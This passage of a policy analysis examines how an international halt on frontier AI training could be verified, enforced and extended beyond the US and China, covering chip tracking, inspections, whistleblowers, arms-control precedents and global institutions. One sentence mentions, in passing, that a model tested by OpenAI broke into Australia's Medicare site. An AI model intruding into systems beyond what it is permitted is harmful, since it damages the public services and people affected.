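| Design | Risk it addresses | What governments must verify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt on large training runs (Scher and colleagues) | Loss of control, and misuse of or war over future models | Where chips are, what they do, and who is doing restricted research | Small research efforts are hard to find, and dangerous models may already exist |
| Conditional treaty (South China Morning Post) | Whatever threats its red lines cover | Test results, and that developers stop when they fail | Tests may find the danger only after training |
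| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | None directly, but it would prepare for a slowdown | Nothing yet | It sets no limit |
| Amodei's plan | Loss of control through a rapid acceleration | The pace of research inside companies | Companies have committed only to the evaluators |
| Slowing the riskiest research (IFP) | A sudden leap in capability | How companies use their chips and staff for AI research | Thresholds are still to be set, and superintelligence may only come later |
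| Joint laboratory (Goldstein and Salib) | War and domination by one country | That no better model exists elsewhere, and how chips are divided | It would build the systems that a halt would prevent |

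## Could cheating be detected?

A government that stopped training frontier models would want to know whether its rival had stopped too. To verify a halt like the one Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors would have to find out where the AI chips are, what people are using them for, and whether anyone is continuing forbidden research. Inspectors could start looking for the chips now if governments let them in. Finding out how people are using them is harder, and research is the hardest to check because it needs so little equipment.

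Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, assume that each government would declare its data centres and the work done there. The other side would then check four things: that the declared work really happened, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared data centres were doing nothing else, and that there were no undeclared ones. A government that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check, so strengthening the other three would do little to stop it.

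### Why frontier training is hard to hide

Most advanced AI chips come from the factories of one company, TSMC in Taiwan, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest features. Governments could count chips as they leave the factory, though counting those made for Huawei in China would require Beijing's consent.

Large data centres also use a lot of power. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 50,000 American homes. A site like that needs its own substation and large cooling equipment, which satellites can see. Baker and colleagues considered monitoring electricity or algorithms instead of chips, but electricity has many other uses and algorithms take up almost no space. AI chips are easier to monitor because they are specialised and bulky enough to count.

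However, a training run far smaller than those at the frontier can still break the draft treaty's rules. At the cautious speed assumed earlier (4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second), 1,000 H100s would reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in about a month. Those chips would draw 0.7 megawatts, less than a large hospital. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to catch the use of thousands of chips over several months. If that means 3,000 H100s for three months, such a run would use about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, nine times the treaty's limit. To catch smaller violations, inspectors would have to rely mainly on knowing where all the chips were.

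### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. (Aaron Scher also co-wrote the draft treaty.) Developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites, so a search for large buildings could miss several smaller ones used together. Inspectors would have far fewer places to watch in the supply chain.

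The simplest method is for foreign inspectors to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave. This is intrusive but needs no new technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses tamper-evident cameras at nuclear sites, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines which of the agency's methods could be adapted to AI. At each inspection, inspectors could ask owners to produce a random sample of the chips on the register rather than all of them.

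Chips could also report their own location. A chip would reply to signals from servers in known places, and because no signal travels faster than light, the delay would show the farthest the chip could be from each server. This would reveal only its rough position and wouldn't require a visit to the owner. But each chip would prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Scher and Thiergart think most chips would need better protection before governments could rely on this method.

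Satellite images and power data can be collected without the other side's permission. They work well for finding large construction projects but can't show what the chips inside are doing. Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement, because a determined state could disguise a site. But disguising it would cost more and involve more people, any of whom might reveal it.

Intelligence agencies would probably have to look for cheating that other methods would miss. IFP, the think tank that wants to slow only the riskiest research, expects governments may need a deal before better detection methods are ready. It wants American agencies to track foreign AI chips much as they track nuclear material, using intercepted communications, human sources, satellites and supply-chain records. Spying doesn't require the other government's consent, but one side may be unable to show other countries its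 evidence without revealing how it got it.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

A data centre full of legal chips could be used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to tell which. The owner would log every job, inspectors would check the log, and both sides would add up the chip-hours. If permitted jobs accounted for nearly all of them, too few would be left for a large training run.

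Inspectors could check the log by repeating parts of the declared work. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. An inspector would choose some of the intervals between copies at random, rerun the training on trusted computers and see whether the results roughly matched the saved copies. If a developer had falsified 5% of the intervals, an inspector who reran 100 intervals would have a 0.6% chance of missing every false one (0.95¹⁰⁰). If the developer had falsified 1%, the chance would be 37%. Baker and colleagues add that some false records might pass such a test, so researchers need to develop further checks on the code and data.

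Rerunning the declared work can't reveal work that nobody declared. Inspectors could look for undeclared work with power meters and other sensors, which show how hard the chips are working without reading anyone's code. But in a data centre of 100,000 H100s, a 2% margin of error could hide the equivalent of 2,000 chips doing undeclared work, enough to reach 10²⁴ operations in about two weeks. More sensors would narrow the margin, but fitting one to every AI chip would take millions of devices. Fitting one to each rack of servers would be cheaper but less accurate.

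Network monitoring could reveal more. Chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, and devices on the cables could record a random sample of it. Inspectors would compare the sample with the traffic the declared job should produce. This is more intrusive than measuring power, and the data centre's owner would have to leave the traffic unencrypted or share the key. Inspectors could see all the traffic between chips only if manufacturers redesigned some of the equipment around the chips.

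A cruder version would limit the traffic instead of reading it. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry text to users but would be too slow for the group to join a larger training run efficiently. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code, and the equipment would need only minor changes. This would suit a halt that let people keep using today's models. The size of the groups would still matter, because at the cautious speed, 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations by themselves in about seven and a half months.

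The most detailed information would come from features built into the chips. A chip could produce a signed record of the code, data and model it had used, so inspectors would have much less to infer from outside. Some chips already offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data and see only the result. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. Each party could inspect the code before it ran, and none had to show the others its private data.

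Harack thinks that this is good enough for commercial models, but that it might be "foolhardy" to trust it to withstand a serious attack by the United States or China. The record of similar security features supports him. According to Baker and colleagues, individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken protections made by leading companies. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw in a chip they have already sold, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

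Washington would also have to trust records from Huawei's chips, and Beijing would have to trust records from Nvidia's. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. It considers separate monitoring devices more promising. These can be simple enough for older factories to make, so the two governments could design them together, oversee production and take random samples apart.

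### Protecting secrets

Inspection could expose trade and military secrets. The weights and training methods of a frontier model are worth billions of dollars, and a government may run its military AI on the same type of chip. The draft treaty's rules on protecting such information conflict, as the previous section explained.

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both governments would build and guard. When a developer ran a job, monitoring equipment would produce a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters computed from the job's data. Nobody could work out the data from the string, and if the developer substituted different data, it wouldn't match. The developer would later bring the data to the neutral centre, where computers would check that it matched the string, run the agreed tests and release only the result, such as "passed".

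The secrecy would also protect the inspectors. A test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. Unlike human inspectors, software can be programmed to retain nothing. But nobody has built such a centre, and governments would have to agree on where to put it and believe that neither side's hackers could get in.

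### Checking the researchers

None of this equipment would detect a new idea for training AI, which a researcher could work out on an ordinary computer. Inspectors would have to learn about forbidden research mainly from people.

AI development has involved a lot of people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 (not including Microsoft staff), 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They propose that inspectors meet employees regularly in person, promise them anonymity and perhaps pay rewards for reporting violations. Interviews could also catch people whose accounts conflict. These methods could start quickly and might reveal any kind of violation, including attempts to tamper with the technical checks.

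The reliability of whistleblowers is much less certain. A government could restrict a secret project to a few loyal people and watch them closely. An employee who reported the project would be informing a rival power about their own country, and might fear prison or reprisals against their family.

Scher and colleagues suggest another way to detect forbidden research. Their draft allows some medium-sized training runs under inspection. If one of these used an unfamiliar method, inspectors would have evidence that somebody had been doing such research. They would not find out about a discovery if its owners saved it for later.

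| Method | What it shows | How intrusive it is | Whether it works today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and inspecting chips | Where declared chips are | High: foreign inspectors enter factories and data centres | Yes, if governments allow it |
| Satellite images and power data | Large sites | Low | Yes, but it misses small or disguised sites |
| Rerunning samples of training | Whether declared work happened | High without a secure place to do it | Only in part, since no shared trusted data centre exists |
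| Power sensors | How much work the chips are doing | Moderate | Not precisely enough |
| Network monitoring | What chips send one another | High if it reads traffic, moderate if it only limits it | Limits are close, but full monitoring needs new hardware |
| On-chip mechanisms | What the chips ran | Low, if the security holds | For commercial uses, but not against a major power |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation, including research | High for employees | Yes, with unknown reliability |

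### How soon could the better methods be ready?

Harack and colleagues conclude that governments can't verify detailed rules on data centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many agreements even if the agreements were needed very soon. The two reports disagree less than they seem to, because they make different assumptions about what governments would let inspectors see. Scher and Thiergart expect that governments with enough political will would make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that states will use their chips for military work they want to keep secret.

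Estimates for individual devices are shorter. Harack and colleagues think companies might design, build and install some separate monitoring devices within several months, but that chips with new built-in features would take several years to make up much of the world's supply. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could develop and test one kind of secure processor in under two years. Owners could then add it to existing chips to save copies of a chip's memory or control which other chips that chip worked with.

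IFP reported in 2026 that, even on an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide were working on the technology, and that most of the promising ideas had no working prototype yet. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million of grants in 2024 for one family of devices, with another $2 million to $10 million expected for related work the next year. According to IFP, a good cluster for building and testing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars. By comparison, four American companies planned to spend $650 billion on AI in 2026.

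Funding prototypes won't be enough unless someone also tries hard to defeat them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends exercises in which experts play the part of a cheating state. IFP proposes giving several teams their own clusters, having them make mock agreements, and offering prizes both for cheating undetected and for catching a cheat. It cites as a model Project Vela, the American research programme for detecting Soviet nuclear tests. Vela began in 1959, four years before the treaty it later helped to verify.

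Until verification technology improves, governments can verify blunt agreements more easily than precise ones. Inspectors can confirm that a data centre is switched off without learning anything about its code, but they need much better tools to confirm that it is training only safe models. IFP therefore warns that "pacing" could turn into a full pause, because that may be the only rule governments could check.

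### How long would the limits last?

The draft treaty leaves groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and developers typically get about 40% of that during training. So 16 of them perform

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second

At that rate they would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, where the ban begins, and 18 days to reach 10²², above which a run needs approval and monitoring. Inspectors could therefore tolerate small groups without much risk of missing a banned run, but would have to rely on the groups' owners to seek approval for runs between the two limits. This hardly matters for now, because a run of 10²² operations takes about a thirtieth of the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3, released in 2020.

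Algorithmic progress would make it matter. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor r each year, the time until it has fallen a hundredfold is

years = log(100) / log(r)

This comes to 4.2 years at the threefold rate discussed earlier, and 2.6 years at a sixfold rate. Sixteen unmonitored chips could then do in 18 days what would take them five years now. So if research continued unchecked, within a few years the treaty's limits would no longer control the capabilities that require 10²⁴ operations today.

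That wouldn't necessarily be a catastrophe, because models trained with 10²⁴ operations already exist and have not disempowered anyone. Suppose the dangerous capability would take 10²⁷ operations today. That requirement would fall to 10²² in 10.5 years at the threefold rate and 6.4 years at the sixfold rate. Nobody knows how much computation the dangerous capability would actually take, so nobody can say for which of these periods the treaty would remain effective.

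The rate is also in dispute. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of language models released up to 2023. They estimated that the computing needed had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. A hundredfold fall would take 2.8 years at the fast end and 7.8 at the slow end. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, so their figure leaves out most of what companies have since gained by training models to reason through problems. AI systems that do research could speed up the fall further. But a halt would leave researchers with fewer large experiments to learn from, and some methods that save a lot of computing in a huge training run may save little in a small one.

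Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement can permanently hold back a given level of capability. They think verification would let governments anticipate the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Scher and colleagues don't think people could defend themselves against superintelligence, so they want to stop the research as well. That makes the treaty depend on interviews and whistleblowers. These checks could start soonest but may be the easiest to defeat.

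Waiting for ideal equipment would also have a drawback, because the computing needed would keep falling. If it fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of 243 over the five years that Harack and colleagues allow for developing verification. Governments that wanted limits like those in the draft would do better to start with intrusive inspections and switch to more discreet methods as these became available.

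### Missiles and germs

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is an encouraging precedent. After forty years of preparing for war with each other, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up a whole class of ground-launched missiles, and each let the other's inspectors into some of its most sensitive sites. They had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Soviet inspectors permanently monitored a factory in Utah from outside, and American inspectors did the same at Votkinsk in Russia. Harack and colleagues say that new ways of verifying missiles helped make the treaty possible.

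The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a much worse precedent. It banned germ weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme through Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the programme's real scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

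AI chips are more like missiles, because inspectors can count them and track them from the factory. But the INF Treaty banned all the missiles it covered, so finding a single one proved a violation. An AI agreement would leave millions of chips in service, so inspectors would have to judge how people were using them. AI research is more like germ warfare research, which can be done in modest buildings and explained innocently. When American and British experts visited several Biopreparat sites in 1991, they saw signs of weapons work, but their hosts insisted that the work was all for defence or medicine.

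Biopreparat shows that a government can keep a very large program secret for over fifteen years, which weakens the case for relying on whistleblowers. It doesn't show that inspections would have failed, since the convention had none.

### Would governments find out in time?

Sceptics of an agreement can accept that inspectors would catch most cheating and still argue that by then it would be too late. Aschenbrenner made this objection to arms control, and it applies even if nobody cheats in secret, because a government could openly expel the inspectors and resume training.

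The usual reply is that verification need only catch a violation soon enough for the other side to deny the cheat any benefit. Paul Nitze, an American arms control negotiator, defended the INF Treaty by this standard. For AI, it requires that

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to reach the dangerous capability

The last term depends on how many chips the cheater has and how far beyond the limit the danger lies. These are the times for two cases at the cautious speed.

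| Operations needed | 2,000 hidden H100s | 100,000 H100s in an open breakout |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 weeks | 7 hours |
| 10²⁶ | 4 years | 4 weeks |
| 10²⁷ | 40 years | 9 months |

A small hidden site is hard to find, but it would need years to get far beyond the limit, giving spies and whistleblowers many chances to expose it. A site large enough to get there in months is much harder to hide. This is a good answer to sceptics who worry about secret data centres, as long as the danger lies well beyond 10²⁴ operations. It weakens as methods improve. If they improve threefold a year, then after two years the nine months in the bottom right corner would shrink to about one month, and the 40 years beside it to a little over four.

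The chance of catching a cheat doesn't have to be close to 100% to deter cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma worked through earlier, cheating stopped being worthwhile once the chance of detection passed about 31%, assuming the other side found out early enough to catch up. If three independent methods each had a 30% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it is 66% (1 − 0.7³). This is partly why Baker and colleagues recommend several kinds of check. But methods that depend on people aren't fully independent, because a small and loyal team could defeat the interviews, the whistleblower programme and the foreign spies together.

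Deciding how to respond to cheating may take longer than detecting it. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty, but it didn't leave the treaty until 2019. Evidence of AI cheating would often be ambiguous, perhaps an unexplained rise in power use or some missing chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments respond in steps, starting with a request for clarification, followed by a focused investigation, a temporary shutdown of the suspect chips and partial penalties. If each step took a month of negotiation, a breakout with 100,000 chips could reach 10²⁶ operations before the second step began. Governments could save much of that time by agreeing in advance that a suspect data centre must shut down within days, and arguing about the evidence afterwards.

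## Would a deal between two countries be enough?

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would bind the companies that lead AI today but not developers elsewhere. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty starts with those two countries, expect that without enforcement in other countries, the next closest developer would undermine a US-China halt, "likely in a couple of years". By then a company in a third country would have caught up to where the American and Chinese companies stopped, and no rule would prevent it from going further.

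### Who comes third?

The strongest candidate is Mistral, a French company. In October 2026 it launched Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters. It published the weights on 29 October, after three more weeks of training had raised the model's coding and cyber defence scores (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ranked Large 4 the best from outside the United States and China, with a score of 38 on its index (Tom's Hardware, *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). At least five Chinese open-weight models scored higher, the best of them 46. Claude Opus 5.5, the leading American model, had scored 58 in September (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, September 2026).

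Large 4 narrowly beat the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 36. In May, CAISI had put an earlier version of that DeepSeek model about eight months behind the American frontier. If the August version was also eight months behind, it matched American models from December 2025, and Large 4 was about ten months behind the frontier when it arrived. This estimate is crude because it relies on a single index. By the catch-up formula used earlier for a US pause, Mistral would reach today's frontier in ten months at its present speed, or twenty months at half that speed. The couple of years that Scher and colleagues allow may therefore be slightly too long.

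Going beyond today's frontier would take far more computing power than Mistral is known to have. Mistral says it trained its earlier model, Large 3, on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which do arithmetic about as fast as H100s. The table uses the cautious speed assumed earlier to compare a cluster of that size with a site of about one gigawatt, which could power roughly a million H100s.

| Operations needed | 3,000 chips | 1 million chips |
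|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 10 days | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁶ | 2.6 years | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ | 26 years | 4 weeks |

The job would take less than 26 years if methods kept improving. At the threefold yearly rate discussed earlier, the owner of the small cluster could wait three years and then finish it in one more year. Methods would probably improve more slowly if American and Chinese companies had stopped their research, but Mistral now uses newer, faster chips, which would also shorten the job.

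Few developers outside the two countries have much computing power of their own. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves about 18% for everyone else. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so the rest of the world may have about three million. These are spread over many countries, and some belong to American companies. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. The writer Dror Poleg, using Epoch's database of notable models, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing used to train frontier models.

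This could change within a few years. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 gigawatts of announced data centres in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. Some will never open, and American companies may rent much of the rest. Still, anyone who controlled one gigawatt of this capacity could do as much computation in a month as Mistral's old cluster could do in decades.

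### The countries that make the chips

The two powers could prevent this by controlling who gets chips, but they would need help from other countries, starting with the Netherlands, home of ASML, and Taiwan, home of TSMC. TSMC makes most AI chips using versions of a single process, which Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run. Two or three companies, mostly South Korean, dominate production of the fast memory that AI chips need. Japan supplies materials. *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization*, an undated page with no named author, puts Japanese companies' share at 55% for silicon wafers and 70% for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in printing circuits, but these figures are rough at best.

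China's own chip industry still depends on foreign suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output of AI computing power, already tiny beside Nvidia's, could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips.

An agreement would be very hard to get around if all these suppliers cooperated, because no outsider could secretly rebuild the whole supply chain. If one of them refused, chips could reach countries that hadn't signed.

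Taiwan is the most awkward case, because Beijing claims the island as its own. Scher and colleagues cite Taiwan's approach to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. Taiwan isn't a party to the treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States. It could treat an AI agreement the same way. However, the draft's technical body would have to tell Beijing whatever it learned about TSMC's factories, and Taiwan has much more to fear from that than from nuclear inspectors.

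### Models nobody can recall

No agreement could withdraw the open-weight models already in circulation, however many countries signed it. Scher and colleagues accept that people will go on using them. Their draft agreement limits further training of old models, but the limit is well above the small amount of training needed to remove a model's safeguards. They also warn that a new prompting method could make an old model perform much better on some critical test without any further training.

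Released models therefore set a minimum capability that anyone can have, and each new release raises it. A US-China deal could slow this down considerably, since the best open-weight models in October were Chinese. But Mistral would then be the leading publisher of new open-weight models, and it might benefit from the deal. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that the company is pitching Large 4 to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI, and a halt agreed by the US and China would give more businesses that worry.

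### Bringing in the rest

Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by the US and China could attract nearly every other state. Members could keep buying and using AI chips if they accepted monitoring, and might also get security benefits. The draft agreement would, by default, allow chip sales between members and block sales to anyone else. Sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members, would need both US and Chinese consent, because a country might otherwise join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries, but the coalition could later cut off that access and their use of AI services.

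A state that carried on anyway would face sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, or if there was no time to try them, the draft would let any member sabotage the project electronically, seize its chips or attack its data centres. The attacker would need credible evidence that the project was aimed at superintelligence. It would have to state publicly what it was targeting and under what conditions it would end the attack, and it could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. The American and Chinese governments would then review whether the action had been necessary and proportionate.

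The draft treats the offer of chips and the threat of force as parts of one system. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares this system to military alliances between former enemies facing an urgent common threat, such as the Western Allies and the Soviet Union against Germany. The comparison explains why bitter rivals might cooperate, but Germany had already invaded the Soviet Union when that alliance began. No superintelligence has attacked anyone yet, so governments that doubt one ever will don't have the same reason to join.

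### Could force start the war it was meant to prevent?

On present evidence, France is the country most likely to catch up with the United States and China. It has nuclear weapons and is an American ally. India, another nuclear power, has announced about five gigawatts of data centres. An attack on either country could end in nuclear war, so the United States and China seem very unlikely to bomb data centres there.

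To limit this danger, the draft requires members to promise not to retaliate against a justified attack. But countries that never joined have made no such promise, and they are the most likely targets.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) replies that the agreement would give states alternatives to fighting, including verification, a dispute procedure and an orderly way to withdraw. A member accused of cheating would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues add that frightened states will use force whatever a treaty's terms, so it is better to agree in advance when they may. This is a good reply about disputes between members, who would have inspectors and a deadline, but it does much less to address outsiders. The coalition would have only pressure and force to use against them, and would have to rely on pressure if the outsider had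 nuclear weapons.

### Rule by two powers

Other countries would also have reason to object to how the draft distributes power. Only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council at first. The Council could amend the agreement for everyone by itself and ignore amendments that members suggested. The terms could therefore change after a country joined, and it could not leave without giving up its AI chips. American and Chinese inspectors could examine its companies' training data and code, but it could inspect American and Chinese companies only if the Council approved.

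Scher and colleagues defend the small Council by arguing that fewer members can act faster and that no agreement can work without the US and China. They could also reply that other countries have little say now. Australia, for example, had no say in how OpenAI tested the model that broke into Australia's Medicare site. Even so, a country with little say over a foreign company may not want to give two foreign governments formal authority over its own companies.

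Resentment would matter less if every holdout were weak, but staying out would become more valuable as more countries stopped, because a holdout could attract researchers and investors with nowhere else to go. Countries essential to the chip supply could demand major concessions for signing. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons, and North Korea left it. The world has survived those four failures so far. But Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence built outside the agreement they propose would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange, so the agreement could not allow even one.

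A country that stayed out would still need chips, and the coalition would control nearly all of them. So only the few countries that make chips or already have a lot of them would have much bargaining power outside the deal. Giving those countries seats on the Council would be easier than coercing them, though each extra veto would slow decisions.

### Could middle powers go first?

The NUS Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argues that the US and China have chosen self-interest over cooperation, so it is now up to middle powers in Europe and parts of Asia, along with Canada and Australia, to build international safety rules.

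The most ambitious version is a binding agreement among middle powers to prevent superintelligence anywhere, including in the United States and China. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware and software with outsiders and stop buying their AI services. As an outsider's research became more dangerous, members would move together from targeted sanctions to a full economic embargo, and in extreme cases would claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. Each new member would increase the pressure on outsiders to join, until one superpower joined to isolate the other.

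By rough current figures, the European Union and India together would just pass both thresholds. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia would easily pass the economic one but have less than a tenth of the world's people. The coalition would therefore need India or several other large developing countries, which may care more about growth than about superintelligence.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* says no coalition of middle powers could match what the biggest American companies are investing. It advises these countries to concentrate on critical and regulated uses of AI, where security and control matter more than cost. That might make them less dependent on the superpowers, but it wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence.

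Other countries' strongest leverage is the chip supply. According to Stanford HAI, the world's AI computing power has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, an embargo by the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would leave American and Chinese companies after a year with less than a third (1/3.3) of the computing power they had expected. They would keep what they already had, which might be enough to build superintelligence if it were close.

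These countries might not dare. Their chip companies depend on American customers, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend on American protection. Washington could also offer each country a separate deal to leave the coalition. Supporters suggest heavy penalties for defectors, but concede that the coalition will hold only if its members' governments really fear superintelligence. Middle powers are therefore better placed to demand a voice in a US-China agreement, which couldn't control chips without them, than to force one on two unwilling superpowers.

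### Which risks two countries could handle

The race to superintelligence is mainly a US-China problem for now. If both countries stopped, Mistral or a similar company would probably need one to two years to reach today's frontier, and longer to get far beyond it unless it got access to a much larger data centre. The two governments could use that time to bring the chipmaking countries, and then everyone else, into the agreement. They would have less time if they waited until models were close to automating AI research, because the next developer would then have less progress left to make.

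They could also do a lot by themselves to avoid a war between them over AI, since each mostly fears the other.

Misuse is different because an attacker needs only one capable model from one country. On a test of carrying out a cyberattack from start to finish, Mistral's Large 4 scored 82%, which the company called the highest of any model, according to Tom's Hardware. GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1%, and both declined some of the tasks. American safeguards do little to stop someone who can download a French model that will carry out the attack. To limit misuse, an agreement on open-weight releases would have to include every country with a capable developer, and it would still come too late for the models already published.

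For those models, the remaining option is defence. Scher and colleagues think that people may eventually be able to secure all critical computer systems against AI attacks, but that attackers will probably be able to launch them before then. Governments can shorten the period in between by protecting their own hospitals and power grids now, without anyone else's agreement.

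## Would global institutions do better than a deal between two powers?

A US-China agreement would leave a French company free to publish a model that helps hackers, and most of the world would have no say in the rules. An institution open to every state might fix both problems. But "global governance" can mean anything from a panel of scientists to a world police force.

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, sorted the tasks a global body could take on and matched them with existing institutions. They don't claim their grouping is the best one, and they point out weaknesses in every model they describe. Some of the eleven co-authors worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

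### What could a global body do?

The usual model for scientific assessment is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its scientists review published research and judge how certain the findings are. One recent assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. Government delegates must then agree on the wording of the key documents line by line, which makes it hard for them to dispute the findings later.

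An AI panel would have less published evidence to review, because companies hold much of what anyone knows about frontier models and can keep it secret. In 2023, Ho and colleagues found little research on the risks of advanced AI and warned that experts without an established science to rely on would find it harder to resist political pressure. An IPCC assessment takes more than five years, and the models described in an AI report that took that much time would be long obsolete. Even an excellent report might change little. Yearly carbon dioxide emissions have grown by more than half since the IPCC published its first report in 1990.

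The model for safety standards is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. It writes standards that governments put into their own laws, and audits whether they have done so. ICAO can't fine anybody, but other countries can ban flights from a country that falls short. Ho and colleagues suggest that states could refuse to import AI from countries without certified regulation. That would be harder to enforce than a flight ban, because anyone can download an open-weight model, whereas an aircraft has to land where officials can stop it. Airlines also mostly want the rules to work, because they lose customers when planes crash, whereas an AI company might gain a market by breaking a rule.

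People usually cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957, as a model for inspection. Countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the declarations by measuring the material and taking samples. If the findings don't match the declarations, the agency's 35-nation board can report the country to the UN Security Council. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an International AI Agency that would monitor national regulators in a similar way.

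The IAEA is a poor model for overseeing the most advanced AI. It mainly inspects countries that don't have the bomb, and the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty don't have to open their weapons programmes to it. The most advanced AI work takes place in the United States and China, so an AI agency that exempted the leading powers in the same way would miss most of the danger.

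The model for joint development is CERN, the European physics laboratory. Its member states share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone, and its scientists publish what they find. Ho and colleagues apply the idea to safety research, with a project that would recruit leading experts and give them plenty of computing power and access to companies' models. Companies might refuse that access to protect their trade secrets. The project might also draw safety researchers away from the laboratories building the dangerous systems. A global project to build frontier models would be harder still. CERN spends a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, a tiny fraction of what the biggest American companies are spending on AI.

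*Domestic frontier AI regulation* suggests that the United States and its allies could conduct frontier training runs in one large joint project. It predicts that such a project would be more peaceful and less adversarial than one led by big technology companies or a single state. Beijing would probably see the joint project as the lead strategy with more countries taking part.

Ho and colleagues cite Gavi, which funds vaccines for poor countries, and the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank as models for sharing the benefits of AI. Governments could offer safe, advanced AI to countries that accepted safety rules or restrictions on military AI. Unlike a vaccine, though, a general-purpose model could be used as a weapon, since one good enough to protect a country's computers could probably also be used to attack them. Many countries would also need electricity, skilled staff and local businesses to benefit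 much from the offer.

None of these bodies can enforce its decisions alone. ICAO relies on states to ban flights, and the IAEA relies on a Security Council where any of five countries can veto action. The closest equivalent for AI is control of chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes barring states from importing advanced chips unless the new agency has certified their rules. That would put pressure on countries that buy chips, but it would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design the best ones, and a limited effect on China, which already can't import them freely.

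### What exists in 2026?

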